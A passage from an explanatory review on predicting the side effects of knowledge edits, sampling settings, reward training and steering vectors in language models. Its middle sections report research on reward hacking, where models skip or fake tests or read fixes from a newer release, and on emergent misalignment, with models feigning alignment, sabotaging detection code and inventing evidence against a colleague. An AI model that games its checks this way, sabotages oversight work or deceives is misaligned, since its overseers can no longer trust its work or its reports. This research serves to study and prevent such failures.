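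The conclusions one can draw from a fact also depend on one's other beliefs. Hase and colleagues illustrate this with a puzzle about ravens. Suppose every raven you have seen was black and only one object remains unseen. If that object is a green apple, you can be sure that all ravens are black. If billions of objects remain unseen, seeing a green apple is almost no evidence. Two rational people can therefore draw different conclusions from the same observation. Similarly, if a model already represents Maria as working remotely, there is no reason for it to change her location to Lisbon. As far as Hase and colleagues knew, nobody had checked such background beliefs when evaluating an edited model.

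Some facts leave several possibilities open. If Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau were compatriots, they might both be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. The philosopher David Lewis proposed choosing the possible world most similar to the actual one, but it is often unclear which world that is. Ordinary edits raise the same problem. If the British prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, he or she could live in many other places.

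Edit requests also lack context. A typical one pairs "The Space Needle is in" with "London" and gives no source or reason. *Knowledge Pull Requests for Continual Document Authoring* (2026) uses an older distinction between *revision*, which means learning more about a world that stays the same, and *update*, which means that the world itself has changed. A request to change Maria's employer could be either. If she changed jobs, it is still true that she worked in Leeds last year, but if the model's information about her employer was always wrong, that may also be false.

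The direction of a consequence may be clear even when its size is not. For example, learning that a newly discovered animal is a vertebrate should change the estimated probability that it is venomous, but experts could reasonably disagree about how much. Averaging their answers might produce a figure that none of them accepts.

This leaves no fixed standard for what counts as a side effect, meaning a change that nobody intended and that does not follow from the intended one. If testers disagree about what follows, one will count Maria's move to Lisbon as damage and another will count it as a sign that the edit worked.

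Hase and colleagues also question whether a language model has a single set of beliefs to revise. It learned from many authors and may reproduce different people's views in different contexts. If an edit fails to carry over to a new prompt, the reason might be that the model is reproducing someone else's views, rather than a fault in the editing method.

The argument is convincing for many cases, but some verdicts are not arbitrary. On any theory of rational belief, an edit about Tirana should not lead a model to identify entertainers as Soviet politicians. The disputed cases mostly involve the likely consequences of a fact, which are the ones a user would most often want the model to get right.

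### Ways to fix a standard

One reply is to test only what follows logically. *ThinkEval* (2025) represents a model's knowledge as a graph of linked facts and uses the graph's *deductive closure*, the set of all relationships it implies. Choosing the rules of inference is difficult. *ChainEdit* (2025) uses the rule that a person's mother is their father's spouse. When an edit makes Carol the father of Alice, the program queries the model for Carol's spouse, gets Mary, and replaces Rose with Mary as Alice's mother.

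Many families are exceptions to that rule. Rose may still be Alice's mother and never have been married to Carol, which is again the problem of several possible worlds. Strict logic avoids such mistakes but allows very few conclusions. For example, Maria's new job implies little more than that she has a job. Writing the rules also takes a lot of work, as *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) points out.

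Another approach is to write down the expected changes beforehand. Slocum and colleagues described each false fact in a "universe context", several paragraphs about a world in which it is true. If gravity followed an inverse cube law, for example, the length of the year might change, or some mechanism might preserve it, and the writer decides which. The researchers then trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents consistent with the description, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The resulting beliefs often carried over to indirectly related tasks and held up when challenged, though less so when the fact was absurd.

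This is probably the most practical answer for a developer, who can check whether the model meets a specification instead of judging rationality. Its weakness is that no description can cover everything. If Maria's mentioned her new city and her language lessons, a tester would still have to decide whether a change in her politics fits the description.

Hase and colleagues' own reply was to build a small world where they could calculate the right answer. They generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences, based partly on facts from Wikidata, in which some facts make others more likely. Where people studied, for instance, affects their probable occupation. They trained an 83-million-parameter language model on these sentences and fitted a separate Bayesian model to the same data. To find how likely someone is to be an architect, the Bayesian model adds up the possibilities for where they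 studied:

$$p(\text{architect}) = \sum_{\text{school}} p(\text{architect} \mid \text{school})\; p(\text{school})$$

Suppose 60% of people from one school become architects, compared with 5% of everyone else. If an edit raises the probability that Arthur studied there from 5% to 95%, the probability that he is an architect should rise from about 8% to about 57%. A smaller or larger shift is an error whose size can be calculated exactly.

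The edited language model always gave the requested new answer, but when the answer to a linked fact should have changed too, it was right 1% of the time. Its answers about other subjects barely changed, so the edit would have looked excellent on edit success and locality alone. The model was tiny, however, and had not learned what words like "and" and "not" mean, so a larger one might do better. The edit could be scored exactly only because the experimenters decided which facts depend on which, and nobody has a list of such dependencies for the real world.

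Later work has looked for standards that don't require a list of consequences. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tests whether a model's probabilities expose it to a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. For example, someone who gives a 60% chance to rain and a 60% chance to no rain should be willing to pay 60 cents for a dollar bet on each, and will lose 20 cents because only one bet can win. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compares how much models change their probabilities after reading evidence with the change Bayes' theorem requires, and finds that larger and more capable models come closer. Both studies concern information in a prompt, not edits to weights. A model can also be coherent and wrong, so one that put Maria, her hospital and all her patients in the wrong place could still pass.

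*Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) deals with the missing source. Suppose someone tells an observer that a coin lands heads with probability $s$. The observer thinks the source is right with probability $r$ and otherwise uninformative, so before seeing any tosses the observer should expect heads with probability

$$rs + \frac{1-r}{2}$$

If the stated probability is 0.9, an observer who trusts the source at 0.8 should arrive at 0.82, and one who trusts it at 0.5 should arrive at 0.70. An instruction to assume the stated value whatever happens corresponds to complete trust, which no later evidence can reduce. Fact edits normally don't specify $r$, so two testers could accept this formula and still disagree about how confident the model should now be that Maria is in Lisbon.

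## Sampling settings and reward weights

Temperature and reward weights are both numerical settings, and a short formula predicts the immediate effect of changing either one. The temperature formula applies to a single token, while the reward-weight formula applies to an ideal training run and only to the prompts used in it. Most of what a developer wants to know falls outside those limits, where the evidence is less clear.

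### The next token

Suppose three tokens have logits of 2, 1 and 0. Dividing the logits by a temperature $T$ and applying softmax gives these probabilities:

| | Logit | $T = 0.5$ | $T = 1$ | $T = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 2 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Token B | 1 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Token C | 0 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Entropy | | 0.44 | 0.83 | 1.02 |

Two things hold for any set of logits. The tokens stay in the same order, because dividing by a positive number cannot reorder them. The *entropy*, which measures how evenly the probability is spread, also rises with temperature. Its slope is

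$$\frac{dH}{dT} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(z)}{T^3}$$

where the variance of the logits $z$ is weighted by the current probabilities. This is positive unless all the logits are equal. At a temperature of 0, where division is impossible, programs take the top token every time. Researchers call this *greedy decoding*.

Two other settings remove unlikely tokens before the draw. *Top-p* keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. *Min-p* keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's. If the program applies temperature first, a top-p of 0.9 keeps two of the three tokens at $T = 0.5$ and $T = 1$, and all three at $T = 2$. A min-p of 0.2 keeps one token at $T = 0.5$, two at $T = 1$ and all three at $T = 2$.

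Researchers disagree about whether min-p is better than top-p. *Turning Up the Heat* (2024), which introduced min-p, reports gains over top-p in both quality and diversity, especially at high temperatures. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025) reports a new human evaluation in which min-p had no advantage in quality, diversity or the trade-off between them. Min-p did well mainly at high temperatures, where every sampler produced worse text than at $T = 1$.

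Penalties can change how tokens rank. A presence penalty of 1.5 on token A lowers its logit to 0.5, so token B becomes the most likely token, with a probability of 0.51. A *frequency penalty* subtracts a fixed amount for each earlier use of a token. A *repetition penalty* usually divides a used token's logit by a constant above 1, or multiplies it by that constant if the logit is negative. All three also affect harmless repetition, such as repeated digits in a long calculation.

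A presence penalty is weaker against loops than it may sound. It lowers the scores of all the tokens in the loop equally, since they have all already appeared, so only new tokens become more likely. A penalty of 2, the most that Qwen3.5-0.8B's developers suggest, multiplies the odds of a new token by about 7.4. If the model gives the next token of the loop a 99.9% probability and new tokens the remaining 0.1%, the penalty raises the chance of leaving the loop at that token to 0.7%. Over one pass through a 20-token loop, the chance of leaving rises from 2% to 14%.

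### Whole answers

The guarantees for one token do not extend to a whole answer, because each token changes the probabilities of later tokens. Suppose a model starts its answer with A 60% of the time and with B 40% of the time. After A it has ten equally likely ways to finish, and after B it has only one. At $T = 1$ the answer starting with B is the most likely, with a probability of 40%, compared with 6% for each of the other ten.

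At $T = 0.5$ the model starts with A 69% of the time, so the probability of the B answer falls to 31%. Lowering the temperature makes the most likely answer less likely. It also increases the entropy over whole answers from 2.05 to 2.21, although it reduces the entropy of the first token.

Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, gave open reasoning models problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning looped in 76% of responses, and the 32-billion-parameter version in 37%. Every model looped less as the temperature rose. According to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), developers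 of reasoning models usually recommend a temperature between 0.6 and 1, partly to reduce looping.

Pipis and colleagues studied the cause by training small transformers to navigate a graph. At one junction, 70% of the training examples took the correct exit and 30% went back to the start. A transformer that cannot distinguish the correct exit from the other four will spread the 70% evenly, giving each exit 14%. Going back is then the most likely move, so greedy decoding chooses it repeatedly.

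A higher temperature breaks this loop but does not teach the network the correct route. In a version where the training walks also explored wrong exits, the network at $T = 1$ took an average of 67.4 steps, against 24.6 for a perfect learner. In another version, where the network had learned nearly the right probabilities and merely favoured the same exits each time, raising the temperature increased accuracy from 44% to about 99%, with walks of normal length. How much raising the temperature helps therefore depends on why the model loops, which a user usually cannot see.

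The same change of setting can also improve one model's results and barely affect another's. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports tests of Qwen3 models compressed to two bits per weight. With greedy decoding, the 32-billion-parameter model looped in 28.8% of responses and had an accuracy of 60.6%. At a temperature of 0.6, it looped in 18.0% of responses and its accuracy rose to 65.0%. The 8-billion-parameter model looped in almost every response at both settings, and its accuracy stayed at 16–17%.

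Where loops are not the main problem, the effects on accuracy are often small. In *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), the models got 49, 50, 50 and 46 answers right out of 156 at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1. The paper interprets these results as a peak at moderate temperatures, but the differences could easily be due to chance.

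*Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) found clearer differences between six models on engineering tasks. Temperature hardly affected two Gemma 4 models. The others did worse at higher temperatures when they answered without reasoning, while gpt-oss-20b did better at higher temperatures when it reasoned at medium effort. *GYROval* (2026) tested eleven models on questions about cultural values and reported no significant difference between temperature 0 and the recommended settings for any of them.

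Temperature is not a dependable control over variety either. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) tested models that simulate survey respondents. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 1.5 increased one measure of the spread of answers from 0.81 to 1.09 for Qwen3.5-9B on one survey, but changed it by at most 0.025 for three of the six models. Raising the reasoning effort from the default to high lowered the measure by 0.07 to 0.17 in the two models tested. Some hosted models replace temperature with an effort setting, which may therefore also make their answers more uniform.

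Like the Claude model mentioned earlier, DeepSeek's reasoning model ignores temperature. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) confirmed this by sending it the same prompt twice at temperature zero.

### The ideal trained model

A reward weight changes which answers training favours. To stop a model from changing too much, developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. The usual measure is the *KL divergence*, the average of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. If $p_0(y)$ is the original probability of answer $y$, $r(y)$ its reward and $b$ the weight of the penalty, training aims to maximise

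$$\sum_y p(y)\,r(y) \;-\; b\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}$$

To find the best $p$, define a new distribution

$$p^*(y) = \frac{p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/b}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

$$b\log Z \;-\; b\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p^*)$$

The first part does not depend on $p$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the optimum is $p = p^*$.

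If two answers started out equally likely and have rewards of 1 and 0, the better one gets a probability of 0.73 at $b = 1$ and 0.99995 at $b = 0.1$. The penalty weight $b$ divides rewards just as temperature divides logits. Only the ratio of reward to $b$ matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $b$.

The formula also predicts a limit on side effects. Two answers to a prompt that earn the same reward should keep their relative odds. For example, if a reward for correct arithmetic ignores politeness, training should not change how likely a polite solution is relative to a rude one with the same result. Polite solutions can still become more common overall if they are correct more often.

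Real training departs from this ideal in at least three ways. First, it can only reinforce answers that it samples. Suppose one answer earns a reward of 1, all the others earn 0, and the rewarded answer has an original probability of one in a million. At $b = 0.05$ the formula gives that answer a probability of 99.8%, but a training run with a few dozen answers per prompt will probably never sample it. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two models without a KL penalty on coding tasks that allowed cheating. In one set of tasks, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120b learned to skip all the tests, while Kimi K2.5 never found a way to cheat.

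The formula also treats each prompt separately, but a real model uses the same weights for all of them. Training a model on code can therefore change what it writes about medicine, which the derivation doesn't account for.

The remaining problem is the reward itself, which is usually only a stand-in for what the developer wants.

### Optimising a stand-in

Developers often train a *reward model* on people's choices between pairs of answers, and use its scores as the reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when training pushes too hard on such scores. They replaced the people with a "gold" reward model that defined the true quality, trained smaller proxy models on its choices, and optimised language models against the proxies. The gold score first rose and then fell as the language model moved away from its starting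 point, a pattern called *overoptimisation*. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the gain in gold score with

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

The gold score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.5, the peak is at a KL divergence of about 7.4, and the score falls back to its starting value at about 55. Gao and colleagues found that the coefficients varied smoothly with the size of the proxy, so a developer could predict the curves for other sizes. A KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance but did not measurably improve the gold score.

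*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same curve in methods that train directly on people's choices without a separate reward model, where it fitted win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far a developer should go with a given amount of data. In a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, they proved that $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ can improve the true reward by at most

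$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of the rewards and $p$ is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a prompt. The budget should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the data. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies the square root of $\log M$ by just 1.4.

They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, the predicted curve had an $R^2$ of 0.992 and a plain logarithm had 0.990, so the data hardly distinguish the two. They also picked or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written, which avoids the difficulties of changing a model's weights.

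Sometimes a model gets a high reward without doing the task, which is called *reward hacking*. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model trained to repair software, describes a run in which the model downloaded a newer release of the program it was supposed to fix and read the fix in it. The developers had another agent attack the training tasks, closed the gaps it found, and repeated this until it could find no more.

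### Mixing rewards

Developers usually combine several rewards, and under the ideal formula the result can be sensitive to their weights. Suppose accuracy has weight $w$ and brevity has weight $1 - w$. A long answer scores 1 for accuracy and 0 for brevity, a curt answer scores 0 and 1, and a compromise scores 0.6 on both. If all three were equally likely before training, the long answer becomes more likely than the compromise once $w$ exceeds 0.6.

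At $b = 0.1$, increasing $w$ from 0.55 to 0.65 raises the share of long answers from 33% to 60%. At $b = 0.01$, the same change raises it from 0.7% to 99.3%. The share still changes continuously with $w$, but after strong optimisation almost all of the change happens within a narrow range, and a developer who tried only 0.5 and 0.7 would not know where that range is.

Testing many weights by training a new model for each is expensive. The formula offers a shortcut. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the ideal models for two rewards with the same $b$, the ideal model for the mix is

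$$p_w(y) \propto p_1(y)^{w}\,p_2(y)^{1-w}$$

The same method can adjust the strength of training if one of the two models is the original. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu and colleagues, 2024) does this by mixing the logits of the original and trained models during generation. The identity is exact for whole answers but only approximate in practice, because a program has to apply it token by token. Temperature acts differently on tokens and answers for the same reason.

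In *Rewarded Soups* (2023), Ramé and colleagues trained a separate copy of a model on each reward and averaged the copies' weights, which gives a single ordinary model for any chosen mix of rewards. They reported trade-offs close to those from training directly on the mixed rewards. No formula guarantees this, so a developer still has to test the intermediate mixes.

### Narrow training, broad effects

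Training can have surprising side effects on unrelated prompts. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples that answered coding requests with insecure code without warning the user. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. A comparison model trained on secure code did not show this behavior.

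The size of the effect depended on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a misalignment rate of about 20% on eight questions that the researchers had picked after seeing interesting answers, and 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The experts surveyed beforehand had not predicted this result.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and found the effect again, with deception rising by 23 percentage points. They then trained 12 open models twice each. Only Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters, became misaligned both times, and three others did in one of their two runs. Knowing the data, the method and the model might therefore not have been enough to predict the outcome of the next run.

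*Position* (2026) reports training models on two kinds of data that don't look harmful, unusual aesthetic preferences and a taste for toilet humour. A judge model rated 5.9% and 4.5% of their coherent answers misaligned, respectively, about the same as other researchers had found after training on bad code. Harmless data may be able to corrupt a model's character, but such low rates may also partly reflect the effects of almost any fine-tuning. For this reason, Schreiber and Goldstein counted only the difference between insecure and secure code.

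Several remedies seem to work. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and found that misalignment appeared late. In the seven runs where it occurred, stopping before that point kept an average of 93% of the skill at the intended task. For GPT-4o, cutting the learning rate to 3% of its usual value removed about three quarters of the misalignment. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) gave models more text about well-behaved AI during their original training. This improved their behaviour at first, but did not protect them from later fine-tuning on bad data.

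Some remedies for misalignment mostly hide it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. The rate was 25% when they asked it to fill in its answer as a Python string. In another test, they trained it on recipes, 20% of which were for poisonous fish dishes. None of its answers to someone bored on a road trip were misaligned, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were.

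A developer who tested only the standard questions would conclude that the side effect was gone. On some questions, adding more insecure code reduced the misalignment, so the amount of bad data does not reliably predict it either.

### From cheating to sabotage

In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that reinforcement learning could have the same kind of effect. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on coding tests, either in the prompt or through invented documents added to its training. They then trained it on real coding tasks from Anthropic's production training where these cheats were possible. One cheat was to end the program before any test had run, which the scoring system counted as a pass.

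The model learned to cheat, as expected. At the same time, it began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and pretend to be aligned. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. Ordinary safety training on conversations made it behave well in conversation, but not on tasks where it acted as an agent.

Three measures helped: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and *inoculation prompting*. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction during training that presents the bad behaviour as acceptable, and removes it afterwards. It cut the misalignment by 75–90%, although the model still cheated more than 99% of the time.

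Two groups had published the method a month earlier under the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) showed that adding a single system prompt could limit the side effects of fine-tuning. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found that an instruction tends to work better if it brings out the bad behaviour more strongly in the original model, which helps in choosing one. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small Qwen models cheated nearly every time with such an instruction and hardly ever when it was removed.

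By November, people had partly foreseen the direction of Anthropic's result. Yudelson and Ivanov point to an earlier argument by the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra that intensive reinforcement learning could give capable models misaligned goals. They also cite 2025 work by Taylor and colleagues, in which training on harmless examples of cheating made some models misaligned in other ways. However, nobody seems to have predicted which behaviours would change or how often, and MacDiarmid and colleagues described the spread as surprising.

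Attempts to repeat the result show how hard such a prediction would have been. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, followed Anthropic's design with four open models. Most learned to cheat, but the misalignment was inconsistent. The worst model had a misalignment rate of 14.8% across all the tests. In one test, where a trading assistant could gain influence by inventing evidence against a human colleague, this model did so 71% of the time. Another model, GPT-OSS-120b, became less misaligned in the same setting.

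They also varied the weight of the KL penalty. With a higher penalty, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model more often reasoned as if it were solving the problem honestly and then submitted a cheat. A developer who raises the weight to keep the model close to its original behaviour would hardly expect its written reasoning to become less truthful.

Yudelson and Ivanov found almost no misalignment beyond cheating. Their models had to find ways to cheat on their own, and GPT-OSS-120b at one point replaced the system's command program with a dummy that always reported success. Yet both models scored near zero on Anthropic's six misalignment tests. Telling a model during training that cheating was evil, which might have taught it to see itself as bad, made no difference. Both models did become misaligned after ordinary fine-tuning on harmful examples, so they were not immune. Yudelson and Ivanov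 suspect that their models learned a set of tricks while Anthropic's learned a general trait, perhaps because the invented documents had presented cheating that way.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested whether documents could do the opposite. They first reproduced Anthropic's effect in Llama 3.3 70B, using 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, and found that inoculation prompting prevented it. They then trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents in which cheating helped developers find flaws. The model adopted this view and defended it in debates.

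After learning to cheat, the model given the documents still became more misaligned than models without them, scoring 0.37–0.55 across runs against 0.25–0.36. A second set of documents linked cheating to a preference for judging actions by their consequences, and that link carried over as intended. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association more easily than they can override an old one. This rule would be useful for forecasting, but the evidence for it is limited to one model and one example each of creating and overriding an association.

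### Predicting the spread

Broad effects may still follow regular patterns. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five open models to give unsafe advice on one subject and measured how often they did so on others. They related the two rates with

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the *probit* function, which turns 50% into 0 and 84% into about 1. With invented values of −0.8 for $\alpha$ and 0.6 for $\beta$, a model that gives unsafe medical advice 50% of the time would give unsafe advice on home repairs 21% of the time. At 90% for medicine, the rate for repairs would be 49%.

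For each pair of subjects, all five models fell near the same line, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.9. Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the number of trainable values mostly moved a model along the line. Training only three of the last layers made the line less steep, so less of the unsafe behaviour spread for the same amount learned. Predictions for a left-out model, based on the other models, had a median $R^2$ of 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for excessive flattery. The method therefore has predictive power, but someone must first train several models on the same subjects to find the line.

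This seems to conflict with Schreiber and Goldstein's advice to stop early, since a shorter run should only move a model down the line and weaken the intended behaviour too. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues also tried different learning schedules in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) and found none that clearly gave better general behaviour for the same success in training. The subject of the training data may partly explain the conflict, because insecure code is further from ordinary conversation than bad medical advice, and Schreiber and Goldstein found the two effects of medical training harder to separate.

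Ideally, a developer could forecast the effects of training from the data alone. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests forecasters on more than 5,000 questions about whether training a certain model on a certain dataset would noticeably increase a certain fault, such as deception. One of its measures is *AUROC*, the chance that a case where the fault increased gets a higher forecast than a case where it did not. Guessing gives 0.5. Leading language models scored between 0.48 and 0.65, and models asked about their own future behaviour scored 0.45.

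Their own method reached 0.80. A language model rates how strongly the dataset encourages the fault and how broadly it encourages bad behaviour. A simple statistical model combines these ratings with how often the fault appeared in earlier training runs and how often the untrained model already shows it. The average squared error of its probabilities was 0.134. This is a modest improvement over always predicting 22%, the approximate share of test cases in which the fault increased, which would have an error of 0.17. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well when given the same four numbers, but its probabilities had an error of 0.206, worse than the constant guess.

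Chen and colleagues measured faults with multiple-choice questions. When they used the forecasts to remove suspect training examples, the models usually did better on such questions, but the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear. They tested only fine-tuning on sets of 1,000 example answers, so their scores do not cover training with a reward.

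## Steering vectors and their side effects

A developer can build a steering vector from a few dozen pairs of prompts, without a training run, so measuring its side effects takes much less compute than measuring those of training. Ong and colleagues have measured thousands of these side effects and tried to predict them. However, a vector often doesn't have the effect the developer intended.

### Building a vector

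Suppose a developer wants shorter answers. The first step is to write pairs of prompts that match except for the trait, such as a question with a request for brevity and the same question with a request for detail. The model reads each prompt, and a program records the residual stream at the last token, at some chosen layer $\ell$. The steering vector is the average difference:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_\ell(x_i^+) - h_\ell(x_i^-)\right)$$

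Here $x_i^+$ is the prompt in pair $i$ that calls for the behaviour, and $x_i^-$ is the one that calls for its opposite. Whatever the two prompts share, such as the topic, largely cancels in the subtraction. Differences that vary randomly from pair to pair mostly cancel in the average. But a consistent difference stays, whether or not the developer intended it. If the brief prompts are also ruder, the vector will contain some rudeness. Ong and colleagues used about 50 pairs for each behaviour, and Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) used 100 in *Beyond Multiple Choice*.

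Researchers use "difference of means" loosely for several related methods. An early one subtracted one prompt's activation from another's, without averaging. Another uses the main axis along which the paired differences vary, and a third shifts the outputs of attention heads instead of the residual stream.

To steer, a program rescales the vector to length 1 and changes the activations at the chosen layer to

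$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha\,\bar{n}_\ell\,\hat{v}$$

where $\hat{v}$ is the rescaled vector, $\bar{n}_\ell$ is the typical length of an activation at that layer, and $\alpha$ is the strength. At $\alpha = 0.05$, the added vector is 5% as long as a typical activation. Ong and colleagues add it at every token of the prompt and the answer. All later layers then work from the shifted activations, and attention carries the shift to later tokens.

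No formula gives the best layer or strength, so developers search for them. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026), which steers a model's prose between calm and stormy weather, describes a search over 28 layers and 8 strengths. The middle layers at fairly high strengths gave the most control, but the text became less coherent as the strength rose. It was also easier to make a calm passage stormy than to make a stormy one calm, so results in one direction don't reliably predict results in the other.

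Good steering strengths do not carry over between models. Ong and colleagues looked for the widest range of strengths in which the text stayed coherent. The upper limit was between 0.008 and 0.06 for Gemma-3-4B, depending on the behaviour, and between 0.3 and 0.8 for Qwen2.5-7B. The limits differed by at least a factor of five, even after they had adjusted for the length of each model's activations.

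### Vectors that fail or push backwards

A steering vector can work on average and still fail on many inputs. Braun (2025) recounts in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that Tan and colleagues showed this in 2024. Some of their vectors had little effect on certain inputs or pushed the model in the wrong direction, and some behaviours could not be steered at all.

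Braun looked for the cause in the activations, using 36 sets of two-choice questions and the model Llama 2 7B Chat. One measure, *directional agreement*, is the average cosine similarity between each pair's activation difference and the steering vector. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.) Suppose two pairs have differences of $(1, 0.1)$ and $(1, -0.1)$. The steering vector is their average, $(1, 0)$, and the agreement is above 0.99. Differences of $(1, 3)$ and $(1, -3)$ give the same steering vector, but the agreement is only 0.32 because neither difference points close to that direction.

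Higher agreement and greater *separability* both predicted more reliable steering. Separability measures how cleanly the activations for the two kinds of example divide along the vector. A developer can compute both measures from unsteered activations, before steering the model. Braun also compared seven ways of writing the prompts, which produced vectors that pointed in noticeably different directions but worked about equally well.

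Vectors with good geometry can still fail to steer a model. *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* (2026) tested vectors for occupations in two models. The Llama vectors were stable and easy to tell apart, even for closely related jobs, but they barely steered the model. In Qwen, adding a vector shifted how often the model expressed the corresponding role by about 23 percentage points. The tests ruled out a programming error and the vectors' geometry as reasons for the weak effect in Llama, but did not find the cause.

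Some steering vectors don't distinguish the goal they target from a competing one. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) reports tests of paired vectors for competing ethical theories in OLMo and Qwen. The two vectors in a pair moved the scores for both theories in the same direction or left them unchanged. The researchers had predicted this failure in writing before generating the answers, and the prediction held for both models on two new sets of situations.

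*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) traces part of the problem to "sharp" directions, along which a slight change to the vector abruptly alters the model's behaviour. The vector's components along these directions make up 1–5% of its squared length but account for a disproportionate share of the change in next-token probabilities. Removing them leaves a vector whose cosine similarity to the original is above 0.974. Two nearly identical vectors can therefore disturb a model to very different degrees, which makes their similarity a poor basis for predicting side effects.

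Whether a vector works may also depend on how it is tested. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) applied the same vectors at the same strength while models answered questionnaires about risk and did tasks that involved taking risks. The vectors that changed the models' answers were largely different from those that changed their behaviour. A developer who checked a vector by asking the model to describe itself could easily approve one that left its choices unchanged.

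Increasing a steering vector's strength does not always produce more of the same behaviour. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) used gradient descent to find one vector that produced four different behaviours at four strengths. In a second experiment, two vectors each produced their own behaviour, but their sum produced an unrelated third one.

Hewitt searched for these vectors, so finding them proves that they exist but not that they are common. Hewitt expects this objection and replies that difference-of-means vectors are no more natural. In practice, Ong and colleagues found that effects rose or fell roughly linearly with steering strength, as long as the text stayed coherent. A curve fit the data only slightly better than a straight line.

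### Strong pushes and random vectors

Steering too strongly degrades the text. Braun and colleagues steered 13 models while they summarised chats, news and scientific papers. Sentiment, topic and readability responded well to steering. When the vector was scaled to more than about twice its original length, however, the models began to invent facts that suited the steering, and at higher strengths they repeated words associated with the vector. A developer who steers a model away from one kind of repetition could therefore cause another. Larger models withstood strong steering better.

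A large enough push in any direction will change what a model writes, so a fair test compares the steering vector with random vectors of the same length. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) ran this control while trying to shorten Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning by removing unnecessary second thoughts. This problem is close to the "Wait" loops of the small Qwen model.

Vitenko built the direction with two models, one that translates activations into text and one that translates text back into activations. At 35 points in one solution, just before the model expressed doubt, Vitenko edited the description of the activation so that it predicted a normal next step. The second model turned the original and edited descriptions into activations, and the direction was the average difference between them. During generation, a program added the direction at paragraph breaks after the first 256 tokens.

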